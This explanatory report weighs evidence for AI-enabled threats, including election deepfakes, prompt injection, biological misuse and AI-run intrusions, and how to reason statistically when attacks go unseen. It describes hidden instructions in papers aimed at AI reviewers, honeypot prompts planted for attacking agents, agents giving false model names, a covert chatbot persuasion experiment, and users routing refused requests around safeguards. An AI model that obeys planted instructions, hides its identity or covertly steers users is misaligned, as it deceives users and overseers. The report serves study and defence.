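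The new reason makes little sense, because the word "yes" has no special value for cloning a voice. Cloning software needs only a short recording, and a criminal could get one by phoning somebody. Someone who answers "Who is this, and how did you get my number?" gives the caller a much better sample than someone who says "yes". Avoiding one word is no protection, although hanging up early does leave the caller with less speech. Many people have also posted minutes of clear speech online, which a criminal can collect without phoning anyone.

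The rumour that criminals phone people and get them to say "yes" in order to clone their voices sounds credible because criminals have used cloned voices. But that doesn't show that they collect the samples this way. The specific claim needs its own evidence, such as a suspect's computer that holds recordings of these calls and the clones made from them.

People who follow the advice may also feel safer than they are. A grandmother who never says "yes" to strangers can still lose her savings to a caller who sounds like her grandson. Hanging up and calling her grandson on his usual number protects her whether the voice was a clone, an actor's or the caller's own.

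### Repetition and correction

People understandably pass on warnings they haven't checked, because a false warning wastes only a minute of a friend's time, while a true one may save him a lot of money. News that a threat is smaller than people thought offers no such benefit, so fewer people forward it. Security companies and news sites also have commercial reasons to prefer the alarming version.

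Repetition then makes the claim more believable. In experiments since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before. They call this the illusory truth effect.

Repetition can also mislead careful readers, because copies of a claim look like independent confirmation. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, and each independent report should double the odds. Five independent reports would raise the chance to 89 per cent. If four of the five merely copied the first, the chance should rise only to 33 per cent. The articles by MIT Sloan, Sivesind and TechRadar all relied on the same paper, so someone who read all three learned little more than someone who read one.

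Corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim, but people may keep using it in their reasoning even after they accept that it was wrong. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. A correction tends to work better if it replaces the old explanation with another one. MIT Sloan's note about "recent reviews" left out what was wrong with the figure. A sentence explaining that the authors had counted every attack by eight gangs would have been more useful.

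A correction also has to reach the people who saw the claim. Sivesind's article still had no correction in March 2026. Pixel Envy points out that TechRadar did not update its first article, and that its later report on the withdrawal did not mention or link to the first, although the same reporter wrote both. Someone who finds the first article through a search engine could still think the 80 per cent figure is current.

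The PromptLock correction was easier to find. ESET put a dated note at the top of its original article on 3 September, a week after its press release. The Hacker News (2025) also added ESET's clarification to its story. Readers who follow an old link to either page will find the claim and the correction together.

### "Not a thing"

Dismissals can also be wrong, and they are as easy to repeat as alarming statistics. Beaumont's criticism of the paper was sound, but he went further in a post that Pixel Envy quotes, writing that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He based this on incident-response work, where investigators keep finding that attackers got in through stolen passwords or unpatched devices.

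Whether he was right depends on what the sentence means:

| Possible meaning | Evidence | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gangs don't use generative AI | Check Point Research found signs of it at FunkSec in January 2025; SOCRadar found AI chats on ransomware affiliates' servers in 2026 | No |
| No gang has attacked with ransomware that gets its code from a model as it runs | PromptLock was a prototype, and SOCRadar's find shows affiliates using AI but not ransomware of this kind | Not contradicted by these cases |
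| Gangs still get in by familiar methods | Mandiant and Verizon found that software flaws were the leading way into organisations in 2025 | Yes for 2025, and largely in the 2026 cases |

The claim that gangs don't use AI was already doubtful when Beaumont made it, because Check Point had published its report on FunkSec earlier that year. The 2026 evidence is stronger, since SOCRadar found the chats alongside the file-locking program. Criminals have also used AI for extortion that doesn't depend on locking files, as in Anthropic's case of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate.

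Beaumont's point about how attackers get in has held up much better. It matches Mandiant's conclusions about 2025, and the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases still got in by familiar methods, even when AI did much of the work.

The difference comes largely from what incident responders can see. They can often tell from the victim's computers how the intruder got in, but those computers may hold no trace of a chatbot that wrote the file-locking program. SOCRadar examined the attackers' servers instead. Incident responders' experience is therefore good evidence about entry methods, but much weaker evidence that gangs don't use AI.

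The later cases don't support the 80 per cent figure either. They show that some ransomware criminals used AI, but not what share of attacks in 2024 involved it. Even if a future survey found that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks used AI, the 2025 calculation would still have been worthless.

Dismissals of a threat are more likely to stay accurate when they have a date and a clear limit. In February 2026, Google said it had no evidence of anyone using an advertised AI agent tool's capabilities in real attacks. Its researchers reported attacks with agents in May, but the earlier statement was still an accurate account of what they had seen up to February. Readers could tell from the date that it might soon be outdated.

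## Which predicted threats have appeared, and which are still rare or unseen?

By late 2026, attackers were regularly using AI agents to break into computer systems, and American political campaigns were spending heavily on AI-made advertising. Prompt injection appeared much more often in research papers than in reports of real attacks. The evidence on biological weapons consisted of tests and suspicious research.

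Comparing this record with earlier forecasts is hard because few of them had a date or a clear limit. "AI will disrupt the election" could mean that campaigns will use AI, that many voters will believe something false, or that a different candidate will win. Campaigns can use AI heavily without deceiving many people or changing a result.

### Election deepfakes up to 2024

Fears about AI and elections tend to return whenever a company releases a new tool. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 partly because people might generate misinformation with it, and Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023 prompted similar worries. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was making it worse. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists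 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared these warnings with what had actually happened.

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls experts warning that deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud could flood the "first AI election". Six weeks before the vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information, according to Brookings, an American think tank.

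In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call from a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact reports that a New Orleans street magician admitted making the audio and said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The magician's account confirms that this kind of misuse has happened, but nobody has shown how many voters stayed home because of the call. PolitiFact thinks the case stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

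Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a voice clone to speak to voters. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and 35 were attempts to mislead voters.

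The researchers also estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. This is a rough estimate of AI's uplift, which is small for a single item. Someone who wanted a thousand different clips would save much more, perhaps several hundred thousand dollars. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the main difficulty is getting people to watch, because the clips would compete for the same viewers and the most likely viewers are partisans who already agree. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* makes a similar argument but allows that AI content could matter more where voters have little other information.

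Other counts also came out low:

- The News Literacy Project, which catalogued misinformation about the American election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes" as AI-made items. Cheap fakes are misleading media that people make with ordinary methods, such as slowing down a speech so that the speaker seems drunk.
- The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified 27 AI-made items that went viral during the year's European elections, according to VICE. It found almost no evidence that they had affected the results, and those who saw them mostly held the same views already.
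- Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive items were only a fraction of the entries in a database of political deepfakes, even around elections.

These counts all leave out deepfakes that nobody recognised, and they can include videos that aren't deepfakes. One video in *WIRED*'s database turned out to feature a hired actor. Brookings accepts that the worst predictions failed but considers it just as rash, given how little data there is, to conclude that "political misinformation is not an AI problem", the subtitle of Kapoor and Narayanan's article. That objection is fair when applied to the effects of deepfakes. It gives less support to the original forecast, because it would have been hard for every fact-checker to miss enough deepfakes to swamp an election.

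### The 2026 midterms

AI-made campaign advertising had become common by the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, an American research group that tracks political advertising, found that campaigns spent under $50,000 on it in the 2024 elections. The group's figure for the 2026 midterms was more than $187 million, according to *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere* (Wright, 2026).

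| Count published | AI-made ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Late October 2026 | 289 | more than $187 million |

For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project staff found the ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers that mentioned AI and looking for AI-made images in ads they were already tracking. They call the result an undercount because no federal rule requires a disclaimer and 69 per cent of the ads they had found by September had none. Better detection may explain part of the growth, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a rise of more than 3,700-fold in two years.

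The wave consisted largely of paid advertisements by candidates and their supporters, which was not what people had feared in 2024. Many of the ads weren't made to pass as real footage. An ad for Michael Lee, a Republican state senator in North Carolina, showed his opponent, a yoga teacher named Jessica Bichler, with her body tied in knots, and openly disclosed its use of AI. A Republican candidate in Oregon published a video of his opponents laughing in front of a Satanic altar. The Wesleyan count includes any ad that AI generated or enhanced, so it measures how much campaigns used AI, not how often they deceived anyone. An ad may still do harm when viewers recognise it as synthetic. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios, in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), that its emotional impact can persist.

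After the vote, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) and Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) both presented the ads as having failed. Wright points to the candidates who used them and lost, including Lee, who lost to Bichler by 47 per cent to 53. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas.

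These results are poor evidence of whether the ads worked. Republican candidates and groups paid for 82 per cent of them, and Democrats did well across the country, so candidates who used AI ads would have tended to lose even if every ad had gained them a few votes. Lee's might have helped him, hurt him or made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to show such ads to randomly chosen voters and compare those voters with others who saw an ordinary ad or none. CNA's "did not seem to sway" is therefore more accurate than "didn't sway".

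Covert operations continued alongside the advertising. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Abdiaziz Ahmed, 2026) describes how they tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. This partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution, because a published story can reach an outlet's existing readers. Publication doesn't show how many people read or believed the stories.

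Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. In further tests in October, chatbots still made fake election images. Campaigns had already been using AI images for months by then, so these tests are better evidence of weak safeguards than of future threats.

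Counting deepfakes also misses a harm that may be more serious. The law professor Nate Persily told Axios that the main danger is dishonest people dismissing real recordings as fake, more than fakes duping people. A politician can deny an authentic recording without using AI, as long as the public knows that deepfakes exist, so a deepfake database would not record the case.

### Strong persuasion in experiments, weak persuasion over eight weeks

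Experiments give some reason to take the warnings seriously. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than questionnaire answers.

A second experiment, with 3,160 people, came closer to testing secret influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against its users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, those opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

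The chatbot could evidently change people's minds about this policy, so something else must explain the small effect of covert persuasion. The subject may have seldom come up, and users who wanted help with something else may have paid little attention to the argument, whereas in an open debate a person spends the whole conversation on one question.

A chatbot's effect on an electorate depends on how many voters talk to it as well as on how persuasive it is. If a campaign gets one voter in 500 to debate its chatbot, a shift of 21 points among those voters moves average opinion by about 0.04 of a point. If someone secretly controlled a chatbot that half of all voters used, a shift of 1 point among its users would move the average by half a point, about 12 times as much. Both estimates assume that the shifts last and carry over to votes, which is a lot to assume from opinions about one policy.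 An anonymous propagandist can't attempt covert persuasion on that larger scale without getting control of a chatbot that millions of people already use.

Neither experiment tested a 30-second advertisement, which can't answer a viewer's objections. The midterms therefore don't contradict the laboratory results.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is a particular danger for AI agents, because they read emails, web pages and documents in which strangers can hide instructions. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) showed that attackers could control applications built on language models by planting instructions where the applications would retrieve them.

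Researchers have since found the weakness in widely used products. Pustozerova and colleagues list several flaws that have entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, including EchoLeak from 2025 and ShareLeak and Reprompt from 2026. These are still demonstrations, but they are stronger evidence than a laboratory test because they involve software that companies had already sold to customers.

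People have tried prompt injection outside the laboratory. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers that told any AI reviewer to give a favourable opinion. The academics responsible wanted good reviews, but it isn't clear that any of them got one this way. More recently, Anthropic included prompt injection against two kinds of AI software in a list of methods that opportunistic hackers use. The list includes no numbers and no description of a victim.

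Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, conclude that research on attacks against AI systems is extensive but that there are "relatively few documented operational incidents". Like Hughes and colleagues, they attribute this to criminals already having cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. That would also help explain why prompt injection ranked so much lower in OWASP's incident records than in its experts' list.

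The explanation is plausible, but the two studies that Pustozerova and colleagues cite for it date from 2023 and 2024, before companies gave agents access to so many of their systems. The researchers say the prevalence of such attacks is low but don't give a rate. They also write that attackers are increasingly targeting agents, and both claims could well be true.

The records of these attacks may also be incomplete. An agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction uses the permissions its owner gave it, so its actions can look like ordinary work. To recognise the attack, an investigator may need to know what the agent read, which tools it used and what it stored in memory. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months but doesn't specify that the logs must record tool use or changes to memory. If an attacker plants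 instructions gradually, the logs may be gone before anyone notices.

A useful measurement would cover how many hidden instructions agents encounter, what share they obey, and what share of those cause a loss. The number they encounter can change quickly. Suppose a company's agents read a million messages from outsiders each month, one in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and the company's defences stop 99 per cent of them. The agents then face 100 attempts a month and obey one. If attackers switch from phishing to hidden instructions, and one message in 100 contains one, the same defences let through 100 attacks a month. A company that had seen few successful attacks would therefore have learned little about how it would cope if attempts became much more common.

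### Biological misuse

Early studies of whether AI helps people create biological threats tested knowledge rather than laboratory work. In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, which reported a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial measured written answers, and someone who can describe a laboratory procedure may be unable to carry it out.

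*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a later trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

Those percentages correspond to four people and five, far too few to show that AI makes no difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers' best estimate from the combined results was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). The trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners in the summer of 2025. It can't show how much help they would get from the much stronger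 models of late 2026.

The results of AI companies' own tests have become more worrying. Anthropic reports that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It can no longer rule out that its current models could give such help, and it has restricted what the strongest ones will do in biology. Bengio and colleagues described similar decisions by several companies in 2025, but those concerned help for novices.

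Anthropic's September 2026 report adds evidence from real use. It presents five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support either medicine or weapons:

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal to alter a virus that mosquitoes spread | Later helped to edit research documents | Blocked the original requests |
| Planning of bird flu experiments | Helped with data analysis, study design and writing | Confined the work to the weakest models |
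| Grant proposal on viruses related to smallpox | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | Let it through, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Collection and design of venom molecules | Helped to build the research software | Mostly let it through |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | Helped with the research and its progress reports | Mostly let it through |

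Anthropic had reasons to be suspicious. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the proposal named a military research institute, and the request came through a service that hid its users' locations. When Claude refused a question, the service could pass it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In the toxin case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain substances vague.

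None of these cases involved a biological attack, or even evidence of a plan for one. Anthropic writes that the people involved are working scientists and that it does not assert they intended harm. Vaccine research and weapons research can involve much of the same work. The researchers' secrecy is also ambiguous, because they were all evading Anthropic's ban on users in their countries and would have had to hide even if their work was peaceful. Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its location rules, so the number of bans would be a bad measure of biological misuse.

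A suspicious request leads to an attack only if someone intends harm, succeeds in the laboratory, and then produces and uses a weapon. A model's provider sees the request and perhaps some results that the user types in, but it can rarely see the rest. For example, Anthropic inferred from later documents that the research on the mosquito-borne virus had gone beyond a proposal, but it didn't observe any experiments.

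Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search is more informative than the five chosen cases because it gives some idea of how much of the work is harmless, although Anthropic doesn't say exactly how many of the 35 it found worrying. It concludes that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of persistent efforts by state-linked researchers to get access.

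*The New York Times* headlined its story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. "Possible" fairly describes the intent, but "blocked" is only partly accurate, since Claude did much of the work the scientists asked for in the last three cases. Andrew Weber, a specialist who read Anthropic's report before publication, told the newspaper that the report's examples were "chilling". The newspaper also reported that earlier examples of AI's biological misuse had generally come from research settings rather than the real world.

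Outsiders can do little to check the cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, partly to avoid putting people in danger. The National (2026) quotes a critic on X who rightly complained about claims that "cannot be verified". The report's recommendation that companies offer advanced biology only to approved users deserves particular scrutiny, because it would benefit a company that plans to sell such access.

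### AI-run intrusions

AI agents that break into computer systems went from demonstration to repeated use within about a year. New York University's ransomware prototype became public in August 2025, and the espionage campaign that used Claude took place the following month. By 17 November 2026, Miessler's ledger listed 79 attacks that year in which AI had done some of the work. In one theft that Anthropic describes, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Russian spies had agents check whether security software recognised their malware and rebuild the malware when it did.

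Anyone who predicted in early 2025 that attackers would soon use AI agents was right. Nobody has measured what share of attacks involve agents, so we can't yet judge a prediction that most would.

### What the quick arrivals had in common

| Threat | Demonstration | Early well-evidenced use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | Brennan Center tests of chatbots, 2026, after real use had begun | Biden robocall, January 2024 | AI is common in American campaign ads; nobody has measured an effect on votes |
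| Prompt injection | Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Hidden instructions in research papers, reported in 2025 | Many known flaws, few documented attacks, no measured rate |
| Biological misuse | Partial only: a written test (2024) and harmless laboratory tasks (2025) | None in Anthropic's five cases | Suspicious research by working scientists; uplift from current models uncertain |
| AI-run intrusions | New York University's prototype, August 2025 | Espionage campaign using Claude, September 2025 | Repeatedly observed; share of all attacks unknown |

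AI-run intrusions had three advantages: they were cheap to try, they served an existing criminal business, and they required no scarce materials or laboratory skills. Thieves knew how to sell stolen data long before AI agents could steal it. AI-made political advertising spread under similar conditions, though the industry it served, campaigns and consultants, was legal. A biological weapon has none of the three advantages. Prompt injection is cheap and needs nothing physical, but criminals already have easier ways to reach the same data.

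Two other cases from Anthropic's report fit this pattern. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Romance fraud was already an established business, and AI lowered its labour costs. In Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, which was only one of the things it had to get right. Its test launch appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why.

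This pattern is easy to overinterpret. Someone who already knows which threats arrived can usually find a few features they share, and four threats are too few to show which of those features matters. The pattern also concerns how soon people start using a method, which may have little to do with how much harm it does. For example, political ads spread quickly without any measured effect on votes, while a single biological attack could be a catastrophe.

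The obstacles to an attack also depend on who the attacker is. A lone novice has little laboratory skill or equipment, but the scientists in Anthropic's cases already had institutional support, and a government that wanted a weapon wouldn't need it to make a profit.

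## What follows when a feasible attack has not been seen?

If researchers have shown that an attack works and nobody has reported a real case a year later, attackers may not be using the method, or they may be using it without anyone noticing. The lack of reports is stronger evidence that they aren't using it when the detection probability is higher. This is the chance that somebody would have noticed the attack and recognised that it used AI.

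### How much silence should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the silence, that attackers are using the method. Let *d* be the probability that at least one case would have come to light by now if they were. Assuming no false alarms, the probability after the silence is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p))

The numerator is the chance that attackers use the method and nobody has noticed. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that attackers don't use the method. With an invented starting estimate of 30 per cent that attackers use it and a detection probability of 0.9, the chance that they use it despite no sightings is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4 per cent. With a detection probability of 0.2, it is 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26 per cent.

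| Detection probability | Chance that the attack is in use, after silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 0.4% |

The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly true only in the first row. It is nearly true in the second row and badly wrong in the last two.

The hard part is estimating *d*. For voice-clone fraud, there are rough figures for two of the steps. Mengesha and colleagues cite a complaint rate of about 4.8 per cent for mass-market fraud. For the other step, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, gave two practising forensic voice examiners recordings of four sentences each. Although the examiners explicitly considered that the recordings might be synthetic, they flagged only two of the four fully synthetic recordings and one of the four that contained a single synthetic sentence. With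 just eight recordings, their detection rate could plausibly be anything from 9 to 76 per cent.

Multiplying 4.8 per cent by three-eighths gives a chance of about 2 per cent that any one fraud is identified as a voice clone. This is an overestimate, because it assumes that every complaint includes a recording and that an examiner hears it.

If each fraud has a 2 per cent chance of coming to light, 11 frauds would give the worked example's 20 per cent chance of detecting at least one, and 114 would give its 90 per cent chance. The lack of sightings is therefore much better evidence that an attack is uncommon than that nobody uses it.

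### The rule of three

Bayes' rule needs a starting estimate, which people may disagree about. Another calculation needs only the number of cases investigators have checked. If they check *n* cases and find no AI use, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true share of cases involving AI is about 3/*n*.

The rule became well known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (*JAMA*, 1983) discussed what doctors can infer when a complication has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated the lesson for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths. It gives the formula for samples of more than 30.

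If AI played a part in a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* random cases include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the share at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small shares, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If investigators find no AI use in 300 cases, the share is at most about 1 per cent.

The 1 per cent bound assumes that investigators would recognise AI use whenever it was present. If they recognise it only one time in five, 300 investigations provide as much evidence as 60 perfect ones. The 1 per cent bound then applies only to recognisable AI use, and the bound on all AI use is about 5 per cent.

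It is easy to misuse an upper bound as an estimate. Finding nothing in 300 cases is what we should expect if the true share is zero, and would happen about one time in 20 if it were 1 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. If a country had a million frauds a year, an official who multiplied that number by the upper bound of 1 per cent would plan for 10,000 AI frauds that may not exist.

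The paper recommends openly stating a starting estimate based on what people already know, and carrying the whole range of uncertainty forward. Even someone who claims to know nothing has to choose a starting estimate. After 300 cases with no fraud found, two standard ways of expressing ignorance in Bayesian statistics give average estimates of 0.33 and 0.17 per cent, or about 3,300 and 1,700 frauds.

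### Samples that are smaller than they look

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent and representative of the population in question. Cases in real samples are usually neither, and some may be useless for the purpose.

The telephone honeypot run by Altwlkany and colleagues recorded 263,099 calls. About three-quarters of the American recordings contained no speech, possibly because the callers' software plays its message only after it detects a person. To analyze what callers said, the researchers kept only the 24,399 recordings that were at least a quarter speech. Anyone who searched this collection for AI-written scripts and found none should use 24,399 as *n*, since a silent call has no script to examine.

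They also published 839 transcripts from 28 calling campaigns. Suppose an analyst could recognise AI writing perfectly and found none in the transcripts. If the 839 were independent, the upper bound on AI use would be about 0.4 per cent. But callers in the same campaign repeat much the same message, so the analyst has checked something closer to 28 scripts, and up to about 10 per cent of campaigns could still be using AI.

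An unrepresentative sample is worse than a small one, because collecting more cases doesn't help. If the gangs that use AI choose victims who never complain, 30,000 complaints with no sign of AI would give an upper bound of 0.01 per cent on the share of cases that involve AI, and that bound could be far too low. Incident databases have this problem because the cases that reach them are unusual in several ways.

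### Old silence and rare catastrophes

A past rate also describes past conditions. If 250 of the 300 cases date from before a cheap new tool came out, only 50 directly reflect current conditions, and the bound rises from 1 to 6 per cent. Google's February 2026 finding on agent tools was out of date by May.

How much to discount the past absence of attacks depends on what had been stopping attackers. If the software was too expensive and its price has since collapsed, that absence is little evidence that attacks remain unlikely. It is still relevant if attackers lacked laboratory skills that AI still can't supply.

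For a rare catastrophe, the difficulty remains even if detection is perfect. Everybody would notice a biological attack that killed a million people, but each year provides only one observation. If the probability of such an attack were 2 per cent a year, it would cause an average of 20,000 deaths annually, yet there would still be an 82 per cent chance of ten years without one. Ten years without an attack can't by themselves rule out an annual probability as high as 26 per cent, and lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 years without an attack.

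We therefore can't tell from the biological record, which contains suspicious research but no known attack, whether the risk is negligible or serious. Better evidence has to come from events more common than the catastrophe itself, such as laboratory trials with novices and attempts to obtain dangerous materials.

### What decoys have recorded

Decoys can record attackers who would never appear in a complaint or a threat report. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, want governments and philanthropists to fund decoys designed for AI agents. They also want existing decoy operators to start recording agent activity.

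One such decoy has been running since 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes weakly protected servers that the researchers put on ten internet addresses for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They hid instructions in the welcome message, in some files and in the output of common commands. One instruction asked any language model reading it to return the meaningless command "cat8193". An ordinary bot can't understand the request, and a person who obeyed it would usually take longer than the 1.7 seconds or so that the researchers' own test agents needed. The project counts a visitor that obeys as a potential AI agent, and one that also responds quickly as a confirmed one.

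The early count in this table comes from *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post by one of the two researchers. The December count comes from the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, and the latest count is from Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

| Period covered | Attempts | Potential AI agents | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months or so | 7,584,034 | 7 | 1 |
| To December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
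| To early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The decoy recorded more than 4 million attempts and no new agents between the last two counts. If it detected every agent, the rule of three would put agents' share of attempts below one in a million.

The post concluded that AI agents were "not yet a significant force" in real cyber operations. That is reasonable for mass attacks on badly protected servers in 2025, but too broad for cyber operations in general. The espionage campaign that used Claude took place while the decoy was running, but its operators had chosen their targets and had no reason to visit a random server. The decoy also wasn't designed to catch people who use AI for only part of an attack.

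Counting attempts is also misleading. The busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts, while an agent that broke in and completed its theft in one attempt would count only once. The 14 "potential AI agents" are also attempts. They came from seven addresses, three of which made ten of the attempts, so there may be far fewer than 14 separate attackers.

Most importantly, nobody knows how likely the decoy is to detect an attacking AI agent. The post lists measuring this as future work, and the likelihood has probably fallen since. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden instructions are generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, and immediately reveal to the agent that it is in a trap. It also cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its prompt listed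 clues to look for, and 19 per cent without them. Palisade's decoy is a modified open-source honeypot, so a month without detections in late 2026 would be weaker evidence that AI agents are not attacking than one in early 2025.

Pasquini and colleagues built traps that don't depend on hidden instructions. In one, a fake server offers login keys for electrical substations, but visiting agents must first name the AI model they run on and write log entries explaining their planned work. Agents gave at least one false model name in 32 per cent of runs. The first name that was not a placeholder or a commonly borrowed name was correct in 89 per cent of runs. When no usable name appeared, software compared the agent's writing with samples from known models. The combined method picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time, and the writing still helped identify the model when the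 researchers told agents to hide their identity.

That 90 per cent describes agents that the researchers had sent to the trap themselves. It can't serve as the detection probability in a prevalence estimate because it doesn't include the chance that a criminal's agent would find the server and take the bait. There is some evidence that agents do take bait. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a paper from the security firm Horizon3.ai, tested 21 models on 10,962 decisions and concluded that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on humans.

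Other decoys pose as AI servers that someone has left open. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) reports that an attacker set up Strix, an autonomous hacking agent, on one of these decoys and directed it at somebody else's systems. That is good evidence of actual use. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, but only about 6 per cent of the addresses asked a model to generate anything. Most requests just checked what was on the server, so the total measures interest in unprotected AI servers rather than the number of AI attacks.

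Ordinary traffic monitoring can't replace decoys. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that such monitoring picks up only AI clients that are detectable or identify themselves, and that attackers run models that are neither detectable nor self-identifying.

### Audits and surveys

For fraud, a random audit would be more informative than a decoy. A bank or police force would draw a few hundred closed cases at random, including ones where nobody had suspected AI, and have specialists re-examine them. The specialists would record each case as "AI found", "checked and not found" or "impossible to tell". Malinka and colleagues advise calling a recording's origin inconclusive unless the detection software has been validated for similar conditions. Cases marked "impossible to tell" should not count towards *n*.

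The auditors should also receive some planted cases without being told which ones they are. If they catch 12 of 40 planted voice clones, their detection probability is about 30 per cent, and finding no clones among 300 unplanted recordings gives an upper bound of about 3.3 per cent on the share that are cloned. Operators of decoy servers can test their own detection by sending agents that run on current models against those servers every few months. Hao and colleagues checked their email detectors in a similar way.

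Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. Asking people who received impostor calls whether they lost money and whom they told would update the 4.8 per cent figure. Asking whether the voice was AI would add little, because the listeners Bhatti and colleagues tested were so bad at telling. It would be more useful to ask for any recording and send it to the auditors.

Better detection also brings more false alarms, and these matter most when an attack has never been seen. *The First Positive* uses the example of a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Even though the test had produced no false positives in 13,000 people, most positive results could still be wrong. If the true false-positive rate were just one in 13,000, only 4.9 per cent of positive results would be correct. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as three in 13,000, in which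 case fewer than 2 per cent would be correct. An auditor who finds the first apparent case of a very rare attack should therefore have someone else test it by a different method before announcing it.

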